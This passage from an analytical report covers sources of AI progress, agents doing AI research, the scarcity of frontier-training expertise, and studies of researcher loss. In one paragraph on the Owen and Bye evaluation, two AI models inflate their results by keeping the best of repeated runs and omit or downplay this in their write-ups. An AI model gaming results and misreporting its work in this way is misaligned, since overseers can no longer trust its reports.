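| Newer text | 1.51x | 12.0x |
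| Newer model recipe | 1.24x | 3.7x |
| Both together | 1.57x | About 15x |

The first two totals are for 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and the last compounds the yearly rate over six years. Patel and Han say data contributed 3.24 times as much as the recipes, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about 1.9 times as much. The two gains also overlap, since their product is 44x, three times what the newest text and recipe achieved together. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar shortfall when they combined changes to the transformer. Patel and Han call the gains mostly independent because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores, but the gains are not independent when measured in compute.

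Their largest training run was also tiny. Llama 3 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, nearly four million times as much, and they suspect that careful filtering matters less at that size. A small model has little capacity to spare for bad text, but a large one can learn nearly everything in its training data. Strict filtering may also leave so little text that a large model has to train on it dozens of times. Meta similarly found that extra training on selected mathematics and code raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a set of school mathematics problems by 24%, but made a negligible difference to the 405-billion-parameter model.

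Patel and Han think their method undervalues model research in particular. Much of that research makes large runs possible by stopping training from becoming unstable or memory from running out. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of long documents. Beyond a fairly short length, the original transformer's demands on memory left the chips almost idle. A 2019 change fixed that but lowered quality, and later versions recovered most of the loss. Such work looks nearly worthless when tested on a small model with short passages.

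The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a 2020 collection, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because its patents, legal opinions and medical papers don't help much with multiple-choice questions about ordinary English. The experiment could also understate the gains from data because it left out text that companies commission from experts or generate with other models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a small model, DistilBERT, that learned from a larger model's outputs and kept 97% of that model's abilities using 3% of the training compute.

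The choice of starting year probably affects the comparison most. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so starting there leaves out the innovation that dominates Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. Adding their 352x figure for the transformer to the recipe side would lower data's share of the logarithmic total from about 66% to 26%. That calculation combines measurements made at very different scales, and the 352x figure is based on loss, which misses most of the effect of better data on test scores. Data work probably mattered more than design changes between 2019 and 2025, but less than the earlier switch to transformers.

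### The bitter lesson and its critics

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known argument for scale. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI and concluded that general methods that can use more computation always work best in the end. In 1997 a chess program used massive search to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, dismaying researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. General methods also prevailed in Go 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton argues that researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed. Building in human knowledge helps within a project, but over a slightly longer period chips become so much cheaper that the knowledge gets in the way of using more computation.

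Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote down a similar view in 2017 and told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that he still holds it. He thinks clever techniques matter little beside a few factors: the amount of compute, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working as models grow, and the numerical stability of the calculation. Much of that list describes what Meta's engineers were doing.

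Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper, thinks AI is now short of ideas. He told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, in which everyone did the same thing until there were "more companies than ideas". Now, he said, research matters most again. He also said good ideas had not needed much compute. AlexNet used two GPUs, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, which he said equals about two of today's. Sutskever has a company whose strategy depends on his being right about this.

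Sutskever doubts that a hundred times more compute would transform the current methods, whereas Amodei sees reinforcement learning improving with scale as steadily as pretraining did. Larger training runs can settle this factual disagreement. Another disagreement is whether small experiments are enough to identify the next idea as important as the transformer. Patel objected to Sutskever that researchers had adopted the transformer because it kept working at increasingly large scales. Sutskever replied that a lab doesn't need the largest possible run to convince itself or others. Muon's history supports Patel, at least on what it takes to convince others.

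Other disagreements are about what to count. Meta could truthfully say that data and scale drove its gains, since it took the transformer from Google, rotary embeddings from Su, and DPO from Stanford. But Llama 3 depended on those ideas, so the credit shifts from engineering to ideas if the question is what the model needed rather than what Meta added. Patel and Han also count the classifier that picks out useful web pages as data work, although it began as somebody's idea.

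Sutton's bitter lesson also supports data work less than people often assume. Millidge compares the billions of dollars that companies spend on expert-written examples to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote specialists' knowledge into rules. Paying for such examples looks a lot like building in human knowledge, which Sutton warned against. The bitter lesson doesn't help researchers choose between an LSTM and a transformer, since both are general learning methods with no grammar built in. But the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows, so someone had to find the design that was worth scaling.

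A published idea has to be discovered only once, but every company that trains a large model has to do its own engineering, even if it can borrow code. So a few people could supply most of the decisive ideas while nearly all the labour went into other work.

### Engineering and invention by AI agents

AI systems are starting to do AI research, and most of the researchers whom Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

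So far they look right. Cunningham and Shetty describe an AI system that wrote a GPU routine for the protein-folding program AlphaFold and beat the best human versions by more than 15%. The engineers who set the task said its strategy resembled the best human one but was "executed better". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI reported that Sol, given a brief prompt, chose the settings and GPUs for the smaller model's later training and ran the job.

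In a harder test, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credit for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the submissions then reviewed the agents' results. One gave a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

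The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and worked out why four rented machines kept crashing. Their initial ideas were also much like the original authors'. But they failed at judging what to do next, which depends on research taste, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped promising hypotheses after small, weak tests. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

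These were two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had their own answers to compare them with. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training a model after pretraining, with 3,000 GPU-hours each. They scored the results against SDPO, a recent human method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither system had seen SDPO. Sol got 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% once they accounted for how much slower its method was. Owen's longer report for Epoch AI puts Fable 5 at 2%.

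Both models exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best one. This rewards luck, since the best of ten identical runs typically scores about one and a half standard deviations above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

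SDPO is a demanding comparison, however. Its human inventors published it because it worked, and most people who spent 3,000 GPU-hours on the same problem would not have matched it either. In a field where a few results are much better than the rest, a single attempt by an agent should usually do worse than a success picked out afterwards.

Owen and Bye also tested models that had already been exposed to the answer. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, did better than Sol but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 started implementing SDPO but stopped after several bad results. These results complicate the claim that agents have mastered engineering. Agents can set up and run an experiment, but getting a sound method to work takes persistence and judgment about whether a bad result comes from the idea or the settings. People need this judgment too, and it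 is neither engineering nor invention.

The systems in these tests date from mid-2026. By November, METR's evaluators were reporting that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Data work may be among the first things to speed up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told Patel and Han that many past improvements in training text look like things an automated researcher could find by training on different versions and comparing the scores. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development consists of improving a measurable result in this way, and how much needs the open-ended research at which their agents failed.

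## How many people know how to build a frontier model

Executives who hire AI researchers often say that only a few hundred people in the world can build a frontier model, which would make those people hard to replace. Published estimates range from a few dozen to about 2,000, partly because the people who give them count different things.

### Where the estimates come from

One of the best-known figures comes from Naveen Rao, head of generative AI at the data company Databricks. In a March 2024 Wall Street Journal article (quoted on Slashdot), he said there might be only a couple of hundred qualified candidates who had trained large language models from scratch or could help with hard problems such as models inventing facts. Fortune (2024) reported this as a couple of hundred people in the world.

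That December, the interviewer in The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024) asked Rao whether fewer than 1,000 researchers were capable of building a new frontier model. Rao said "Yeah," accepting the interviewer's figure as an upper limit. Rao was recruiting such researchers at the time and had sold a previous AI company to Databricks for $1.3 billion.

*Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race* (Heath, 2025) reports a more detailed estimate that David Luan gave in August 2025. Luan had led research and engineering at OpenAI when it built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and now ran an AI laboratory at Amazon. He said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge compute budget to plan and train a whole frontier model. He thought another 500 or so would be extremely valuable if enough of the 150 were there to guide them, and agreed that the total was probably under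 1,000. Amazon had brought Luan over from his start-up, Adept, a year earlier, and he defended the prices companies pay for such people, so he was not a neutral judge of how rare they are.

Other estimates are looser. Eight sources told Reuters, in a story carried by the Gulf Times, that the elite numbered between a few dozen and about a thousand. Fortune (2025) estimated that about 2,000 people were capable of "pushing the boundaries" of the field, a group that must include many who have never run a large training job. Sam Altman described the competition for staff as a bet on a "medium-sized handful of people" (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). He meant the people who might make the next breakthroughs, and someone could be very good at training models without being one of them.

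A headhunter quoted in Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* said about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining. If so, either Luan's figure of 150 for the whole world is too low or he sets a higher standard. A recruiter at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, said the company's 2024 list of core researchers had a few hundred names. That count is based on actual people, but only those ByteDance wanted.

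OpenAI's credits for GPT-4 list 18 core contributors to pretraining and 68 people who worked on it in all. If a dozen companies have had teams of that size, about 216 people have held a core role and about 816 have taken part. These rough totals are close to Rao's two figures, which may therefore reflect how many such jobs have existed more than how many people could do them.

### Know-how that papers leave out

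Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pick up by working with others who have it. In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins described a classic case, in which several British laboratories tried to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that Canadian researchers had recently announced. Collins found that none of them had built a working one from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had one, and some failed even with that help. The builders were not always aware of their own know-how. For example, certain wires had to be short, and someone who copied a working layout could get this right without realising that it mattered.

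Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in 1995, after interviewing American weapons designers. The designers relied on judgment built up through years of testing, and MacKenzie and Spinardi thought this tacit knowledge could die out if nobody practised it. They also cited how long other countries took to build a bomb. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but did not test its own until 1949, four years after the first American test. But a country also needs uranium and reactors to make plutonium, and slow copying is weak evidence of tacit knowledge when the copier is short of materials. The same is true of AI companies that are short of chips.

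Knowing which experiments failed is one of the three kinds of know-how that matter most in training a large model. Papers mostly report what worked, so a newcomer may spend months on an idea that a rival has already abandoned. A full experiment on a very large model can cost tens of millions of yuan, according to Wallstreetcn, so avoiding one bad run can save more than several researchers' salaries.

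Another skill is choosing hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training, such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step. The best setting for a small model may ruin a large one, and nobody can afford to try dozens of settings at full size, so researchers have to know which trends from small runs will hold in larger ones.

The third is diagnosis. If the loss shoots up, the cause could be a faulty chip, a batch of strange text, a rounding error or a bad setting. Meta's published logbook for OPT-175B, its 2022 copy of GPT-3, shows how messy this can be. Engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. When the loss blew up, they usually returned to an earlier saved copy of the model and made each update smaller. They gradually learned which warning signs meant a saved copy was already damaged.

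Luan thinks these decisions are harder to divide among people than ordinary programming. One engineer can build a word processor's save button while another works on the menus. But a language model is a single set of numbers, so a choice made in pretraining can spoil the reinforcement learning another group does later. This may be why he trusts so few people with a whole model.

Much of this know-how is secret rather than tacit, however, so it spreads faster than skills do. Meta could write its logbook down, and a company could email its list of failed experiments. Wallstreetcn reports that some candidates tell rivals how their team works as early as the job interview, which it calls the most frequent source of leaks. Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal code names to draw confidential information out of prospective hires, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars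 have a loyalty problem* (2026).

### How quickly others caught up

Competitors built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, which suggests that the know-how is less scarce than recruiters say. OpenAI announced that model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. DeepSeek showed a reasoning model ten weeks later, and Google followed in December. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 on mathematics and programming tests, along with a paper on how it was trained.

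Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is speculative. It also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the real lag was longer than the public dates suggest.

These rivals knew that the approach worked, which can be a large part of the secret. After the Second World War, American officials had a similar argument about which nuclear secrets mattered most. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, cared most about protecting advanced technical details, while his opponents thought a general outline would save a competitor the most time.

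A team that knows only the general design of a leading system may be able to get most of the way to matching it. Epoch AI describes how a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a protein-folding program similar to AlphaFold 2, within seven months, knowing only AlphaFold 2's general design. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2.

Newcomers have also caught up quickly. DeepSeek and xAI both started in 2023. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, scored 94.1 on a combined set of tests by SemiAnalysis, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier. xAI's Grok 3 was among the leading models in February 2025.

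xAI began with experienced people from places like OpenAI and Google. It also had a very large number of chips, and Epoch AI suspects that its models were inefficient for their size. DeepSeek is better evidence that outsiders can learn to build frontier models, because it recruited mostly young graduates of Chinese universities. But it grew out of a hedge fund that already owned about 10,000 GPUs.

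Rao agreed that fewer than 1,000 people could build a frontier model, but in the same interview he said that Meta had basically caught up after starting years late, and that xAI had done so "extremely fast". He explained this by saying that models had essentially stopped improving, which looks wrong now, since progress sped up with reasoning models. Luan has a better explanation. When the training method changes, the leaders have to discard much of what they have learned, and a newcomer can go straight to the new method. He thinks this is how DeepSeek surprised everyone, and he was counting on it to help Amazon, which was also behind.

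A broader test is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot, so chips alone don't put a company ahead, though Ergo may not be Amazon's best model.

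Open models lag further behind closed ones on tests that developers are less likely to have trained for. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Barry puts the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Closed labs also have stronger models they have not released, so the true gaps are probably larger.

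Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* concludes from the small gap that AI companies don't have much "secret sauce", particularly since open-weight developers have less compute and worse data. Another possible reason for the small gap is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers and so gains abilities without learning how the stronger model was made. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold. A four-month lag therefore overstates how well followers understand the leaders' methods, by an amount that outsiders can't measure.

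### Learning the craft takes chips

People learn to train very large models by doing it, and few organisations can afford to let them. Adept had raised about $450 million, but Luan left for Amazon because he thought each of the main unsolved problems would need a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars. According to Wallstreetcn, the researcher Liu Yu had used more than 4,000 GPUs for training by 2024, when experience with even 1,000 was rare in China. So many investors wanted to back his start-up that he turned most of them away.

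Experts are therefore scarce partly because there are few places to become one. Luan says some of the best people in the field began only three or four years earlier. If each of his 150, and each person they trained, brought two juniors up to the same level every four years, there would be 450 such people after four years and 1,350 after eight. Luan expects the field to grow, but thinks the number of people on the best-funded projects will stay limited, since adding people to a training project soon makes it harder to run.

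Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, studied the development of nine models similar to GPT-3 and found that compute was the largest obstacle to copying GPT-3 in its first two years, followed by expertise. Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion about more recent models. Know-how spreads when people gossip, change jobs or reconstruct methods from public information, but the leaders learn from followers in the same ways. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, put together. Both still spent much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying had not spared them the expense of finding out what works. Even a company that learned a rival's method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it.

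Epoch AI estimates that the top laboratories together probably use less than half of all AI compute. But most of the rest does other work, and a researcher can't learn to manage 100,000 connected chips by working on many small clusters.

### Students of elite scientists

Economists have tried to measure what advanced AI knowledge is worth to the firms that hire it. In a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference, Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, picked about 2,000 leading scientists, roughly the top 0.2% by h-index in each of ten areas of AI. They traced the scientists' doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, including about 22,000 in the United States, and matched them to publicly traded American companies. In simplified form, they then estimated

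$$\log Y = a\log K + b\log L + d\log T$$

where *Y* is the value a firm adds, *K* its capital, *L* its number of employees and *T* the number of these former students it has hired over the years. They also allowed for research spending and for fixed differences between firms, industries and years.

The estimates of *d* ranged from 0.062 to 0.13. Baviskar and colleagues say that doubling the number of these hires therefore raises value added by 6.2% to 13%, but in the equation doubling *T* multiplies *Y* by 2^*d*, an increase of 4.4% to 9.4%. They also describe the effects as particularly large in information services, although their estimate is lower for that sector (0.086) than for manufacturing (0.130).

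Successful firms may find it easier to attract such people. Before the economists controlled for capital and employees, *d* was 0.279, which means much of the raw relationship reflects firm size. Their strongest causal evidence compares firms before and after their first AI patent, rather than before and after hiring somebody's student. The sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

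Only about 21% of these former students who were in industry in 2023 worked for the largest technology companies. There are also far more of them than anyone estimates can build a frontier model. Many of them work on robotics or search and would need years to learn to train language models, but a shortage of people with advanced training in AI cannot explain an estimate as low as 150.

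## What happens when leading researchers die or leave

If only a few hundred people know how to train a frontier model, a laboratory that loses several of them should do worse. Economists have measured what happens after such losses in medicine, mathematics and industrial invention, mostly by studying deaths. AI laboratories have had only a few well-known departures, and these are much harder to interpret.

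### Why a sudden death is good evidence

People who work with a famous scientist usually publish more than people who don't, but that may be because famous scientists can choose talented collaborators and tend to have more money. Comparing a group's output before and after its leader resigns doesn't reliably measure the leader's effect either, since leaders often resign when the work is going badly.

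When a famous scientist dies suddenly, the timing is unrelated to how well their collaborators were doing. Economists can therefore estimate the effect of the death by comparing the collaborators with similar scientists whose own famous colleague lived. Suppose the bereaved group's output falls from ten papers a year to eight, while the comparison group's falls from ten to nine as its members get older. The death then reduced the bereaved group's output by one paper a year, or 11% of what it would have written. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed the same path if nobody had died, so researchers check that their paths matched in the years before.

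### Coauthors and co-inventors

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang started with 10,349 eminent American life scientists, about 5% of the profession. Of these, 112 died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 57. They had written papers with 5,267 other medical school professors. The economists matched nearly all of these coauthors to professors with similar careers whose eminent coauthor had not died.

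The coauthors' output fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group, on a measure that gives more weight to papers in widely cited journals. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and their output never recovered. Excluding papers written with the star made the decline smaller but did not eliminate it. The average star had 47 of these coauthors. If each lost 8.2% of their output, their combined loss was about what four of them normally produced (47 × 0.082 ≈ 3.9), in addition to the loss of the star's own papers.

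After a star scientist died, the coauthors whose research topics were closest to the star's lost the most output, which suggests that they missed the star's ideas. Lost help with grants seems a less likely reason, because coauthors did not lose more when the star had sat on grant panels, and the star's former trainees did not lose more than other coauthors. Azoulay and colleagues do not entirely rule out favours, because stars can help people in ways that the data don't record.

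Inventors also earn less and patent less after an ordinary collaborator dies. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used American tax and patent records to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They matched each one to a living inventor of the same age with the same number of patent applications, then compared the two inventors' past collaborators. Eight years later, the dead inventors' collaborators were earning 4% less than the comparison group and had 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations. Coworkers who had never patented with the dead inventor did not see similar declines, so disruption at the company doesn't explain the loss.

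Jaravel and colleagues think that two people become more productive together as they complete projects, and that when one dies, the other has to rebuild that productivity with someone else. If so, part of what looks like a star's personal value comes from long partnerships, which people of ordinary ability also have.

An employer can make up for some of the loss. *Filling the Gap* (Poege, Gaessler and colleagues, 2022) studied 845 unexpected deaths among inventors in Germany and found a moderate drop in their collaborators' output. The drop disappeared among collaborators at the same company, who were also more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave. Poege and colleagues argue that the company needs someone to continue the dead inventor's projects, so these collaborators can bargain for better conditions and more resources. The company still loses the inventor's own work, and it may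 take those resources from another team. But a rich AI laboratory with many capable staff is in a good position to support a lost researcher's collaborators in the same way.

### Newcomers take over

A field may lose less than a star's collaborators do, because other people can take up the work. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) followed research topics instead of people. They compared 3,076 small subfields where 452 eminent life scientists had been working shortly before they died, some after long illnesses, with 31,142 similar subfields whose star had survived.

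After a star researcher died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, and everyone else published 8.6% more. The collaborators had been writing only about 11% of the subfield's papers, so their decline reduced the total by about 2.3%, while everyone else's increase added about 7.6%. The net gain of about 5% is close to the 5.2% that the economists measured directly, although an effect of that size could be due to chance.

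After a star died, the number of papers by non-collaborators that later ranked in the most-cited 1% rose by 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise. Most of these authors had done little or no work in the subfield while the star was alive, and they mostly built on research by people other than the star.

The stars don't seem to have deliberately kept outsiders out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on government grant panels and only three edited journals. Outsiders may have been reluctant to compete with a leading figure. They published about 13% more papers in subfields that had lost one of the more highly cited stars, and about 4% more in the others. Fewer outsiders entered where the star's former collaborators controlled funding or journals.

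These findings are compatible with the losses to coauthors if a star supplies ideas to people nearby and discourages people further away. They don't show that science gains when a star dies, because the counts leave out the star's own papers. The newcomers would also presumably have been working on something else, so other subfields probably lost part of what the star's subfield gained.

Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their 2019 results to fields with a different structure, such as particle physics, where a few large teams do most of the work because the equipment is expensive. In this respect, frontier AI resembles particle physics more than medicine. A biologist can enter a new subfield with an ordinary grant, but an outsider with a better idea for training a frontier model still needs access to someone else's chips.

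### The dismissals of 1933

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which employed most German professors. The economist Fabian Waldinger used the dismissals to study what universities lost. Within two years, about 18% of mathematics professors, including John von Neumann and Richard Courant, lost their posts. Some departments, such as Göttingen's, lost more than half their staff, while others lost nobody and could serve as a comparison.

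Doctoral students suffered when their departments lost leading professors. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors. When quality was one standard deviation higher, a student was 13 percentage points more likely to publish a dissertation in a top journal, was 10 points more likely to become a full professor, and received 6.3 more lifetime citations, compared with an average of about 11.

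But Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, found no fall in the output of physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their jobs when their departments dismissed colleagues, even very good ones. Jaravel and colleagues, however, cite another of Waldinger's papers as showing that losing a coauthor of average quality to dismissal cut a scientist's output by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. As with the American inventors, scientists benefited from working on the same projects as a talented person, but little from just working in the same place.

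*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares how German science departments were affected by the Nazi dismissals of scientists and by bombing in the Second World War. Losing 10% of a department's human capital reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction lasted. Losing 10% of its physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, but the department recovered.

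This is the closest these studies come to comparing researchers with compute, and researchers mattered four times as much as laboratories in the short run. But the result depends on which of the two a university could replace. Germany could rebuild a laboratory, but it had driven many of its best scientists abroad and could not quickly fill most of the vacant mathematics posts. An AI laboratory can hire someone from a rival in a few months but may have to wait longer for chips.

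### AI professors who moved to industry

In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2022) studied how AI professors' departures from universities affected the students they left behind. They found 211 AI professors who left, wholly or partly, between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took industry jobs and 62 started companies. Gofman and Jin then identified 504 founders of AI companies who had graduated from 84 North American universities between 2010 and 2018.

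If a university's losses of tenured AI professors were one standard deviation higher, about 5% fewer of the students who graduated four to six years later founded AI companies. Those who did raised about $1.66 million less in early funding, roughly 20% below the average of about $8.3 million. Departures by untenured professors had no significant effect, nor did departures one to three years before a student graduated. Gofman and Jin infer that the departures mostly hurt students who arrived after the professor had left and so learned less. The effect was strongest for professors of deep learning and for universities with top-ten computer science departments.

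These professors chose to leave, so their departures are weaker evidence than deaths. Gofman and Jin checked several other explanations for the fall in AI founders. The number of founders of other kinds of software company did not fall at the same universities, so a general decline is unlikely. The local economy does not explain the fall either, since 87% of the AI founders started their companies in another city. The universities also attracted as many doctoral students with prestigious fellowships as before.

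Still, some AI departments may already have been getting worse, which would both drive professors away and produce fewer founders. The study counts companies, so it doesn't measure how much research the universities lost or how much the professors achieved in industry.

### Departures from AI laboratories

No comparable study of the frontier laboratories exists, and people usually base their arguments on a few well-known departures. At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. The founders included at least five of GPT-3's 31 authors, among them Tom Brown, its first author, and Jared Kaplan, who had led the study of how models improve with scale.

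OpenAI did not visibly suffer when Anthropic's founders left. It released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and rivals took about a year to match GPT-4. Anthropic was one of the first, with Claude 3 Opus, and has been among the leading developers ever since. The departures may therefore have hurt OpenAI mainly by creating a strong competitor.

A death removes a researcher's knowledge from the whole field, but a resignation often moves it to a rival. If a group whose work adds five points to its company's score on some test moves to a rival, the gap between the companies shifts by ten points, although the field has lost nothing. The Anthropic founders left OpenAI together, which may have preserved what they had learned about working with one another. *Bankruptcy, Team-specific Human Capital, and Innovation* found that American inventors produced worse patents after their employers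 went bankrupt, especially when the bankruptcy broke up their teams.

In 2024 OpenAI lost many more senior people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the safety of future systems, left in May. John Schulman, a co-founder who had led much of the training after pretraining, left in August. In September the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and two research leaders, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, announced on the same day that they were leaving.

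Less than two weeks before that, OpenAI had released o1, and in December it announced a better reasoning model, o3. Models can take many months to develop, so the ones that come out soon after a departure contain a lot of the departed person's work. o1's credits, for example, included Sutskever, who had already left. These releases therefore don't show that OpenAI could do without the people it lost. In the life sciences, the effect of a star scientist's death took three or four years to appear. In that time, a frontier laboratory replaces much of its staff and changes its methods, so nobody can isolate the effect of one person.

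At Meta, the effect of losing researchers appears to have been delayed. Meta's LLaMA paper of February 2023 had 14 authors. Two of them, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, soon left to co-found the French company Mistral, and Business Insider reported that by May 2025 only three of the 14 were still at Meta. In the meantime, Meta released Llama 2 and Llama 3, which were among the best open-weight models of their time. But Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers.

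Perhaps Meta was using up what the original authors had left behind. But more than 500 people contributed to Llama 3, so the 14 were already a small part of the effort. Llama 4 also switched to the mixture-of-experts design that Meta had avoided in Llama 3, and it faced stronger competition from DeepSeek. Some researchers may also have left because they expected the next model to be poor, in which case the departures were a result of Meta's problems and not the cause.

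### Google in 2026

Google lost several of its best-known researchers within about two months. In June 2026 it lost Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer whom it had brought back in its 2024 deal with Character.AI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold 2. On 5 August Google announced that its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving after 27 years. Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le went with him to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific research.

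That day Google also reorganised the leadership of its AI work, as SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) reported. Demis Hassabis took over as chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu became responsible for Gemini 4. According to 华尔街见闻's *Jeff Dean 27年Google生涯落幕，携三位顶尖科学家离职创业，Kavukcuoglu接棒Gemini 4*, OpenAI and Anthropic had overtaken Google since the previous autumn, and Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was late.

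Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, closed down 4.03%. 凤凰网's *只失业了一秒钟！离开谷歌后，“AI教父”创业了* (2026) put the fall in Alphabet's value at about $180 billion, or $45 billion for each of the four. Investors are unlikely to have valued them that highly. The announcement also changed who ran Google's AI work, and it may have made investors suspect that insiders were pessimistic. Google also did not lose the four completely, since it is investing in Discovery Loop, supplying it with computing, and planning to do research with it.

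Twelve weeks later, on 28 October, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its overall index. Google had fallen behind while Dean, Shazeer and Jumper still worked there, and it regained first place without them, though newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead by mid-November.

The ranking probably doesn't mean that the departures helped. Gemini 4 was well under way before Dean's group left, Vinyals had helped lead Gemini's technical work, and Google was putting more resources into its models. Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind credited the unusually high score of Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon's predecessor, to more compute and organisational investment. The ranking shows that Google could finish a leading model without any of the six, but we can't yet tell whether it will be slower to find the next important idea.

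### What a proper test would need

Even well-measured cases would not settle the question if there were only a few of them. Suppose that a laboratory's annual progress varies by 30% for reasons unrelated to its staff, and that losing a leading researcher reduces it by 8%, the figure for coauthors of dead life scientists. With *n* departures and *n* comparison cases, the loss stands out from the noise, at two standard errors, when

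$$0.08 = 2 \times 0.3 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

This gives a sample size of about 113, but there are only about a dozen frontier laboratories, so researchers would have to compare teams inside laboratories. They would need monthly records of each team's members, the GPU-hours it used, and the compute-equivalent gains of the methods it developed. They could match each team that lost somebody to a similar team that didn't and follow both for several years. They should date each method from its first successful experiment, because using the release date would credit departed people's work to those who stayed.

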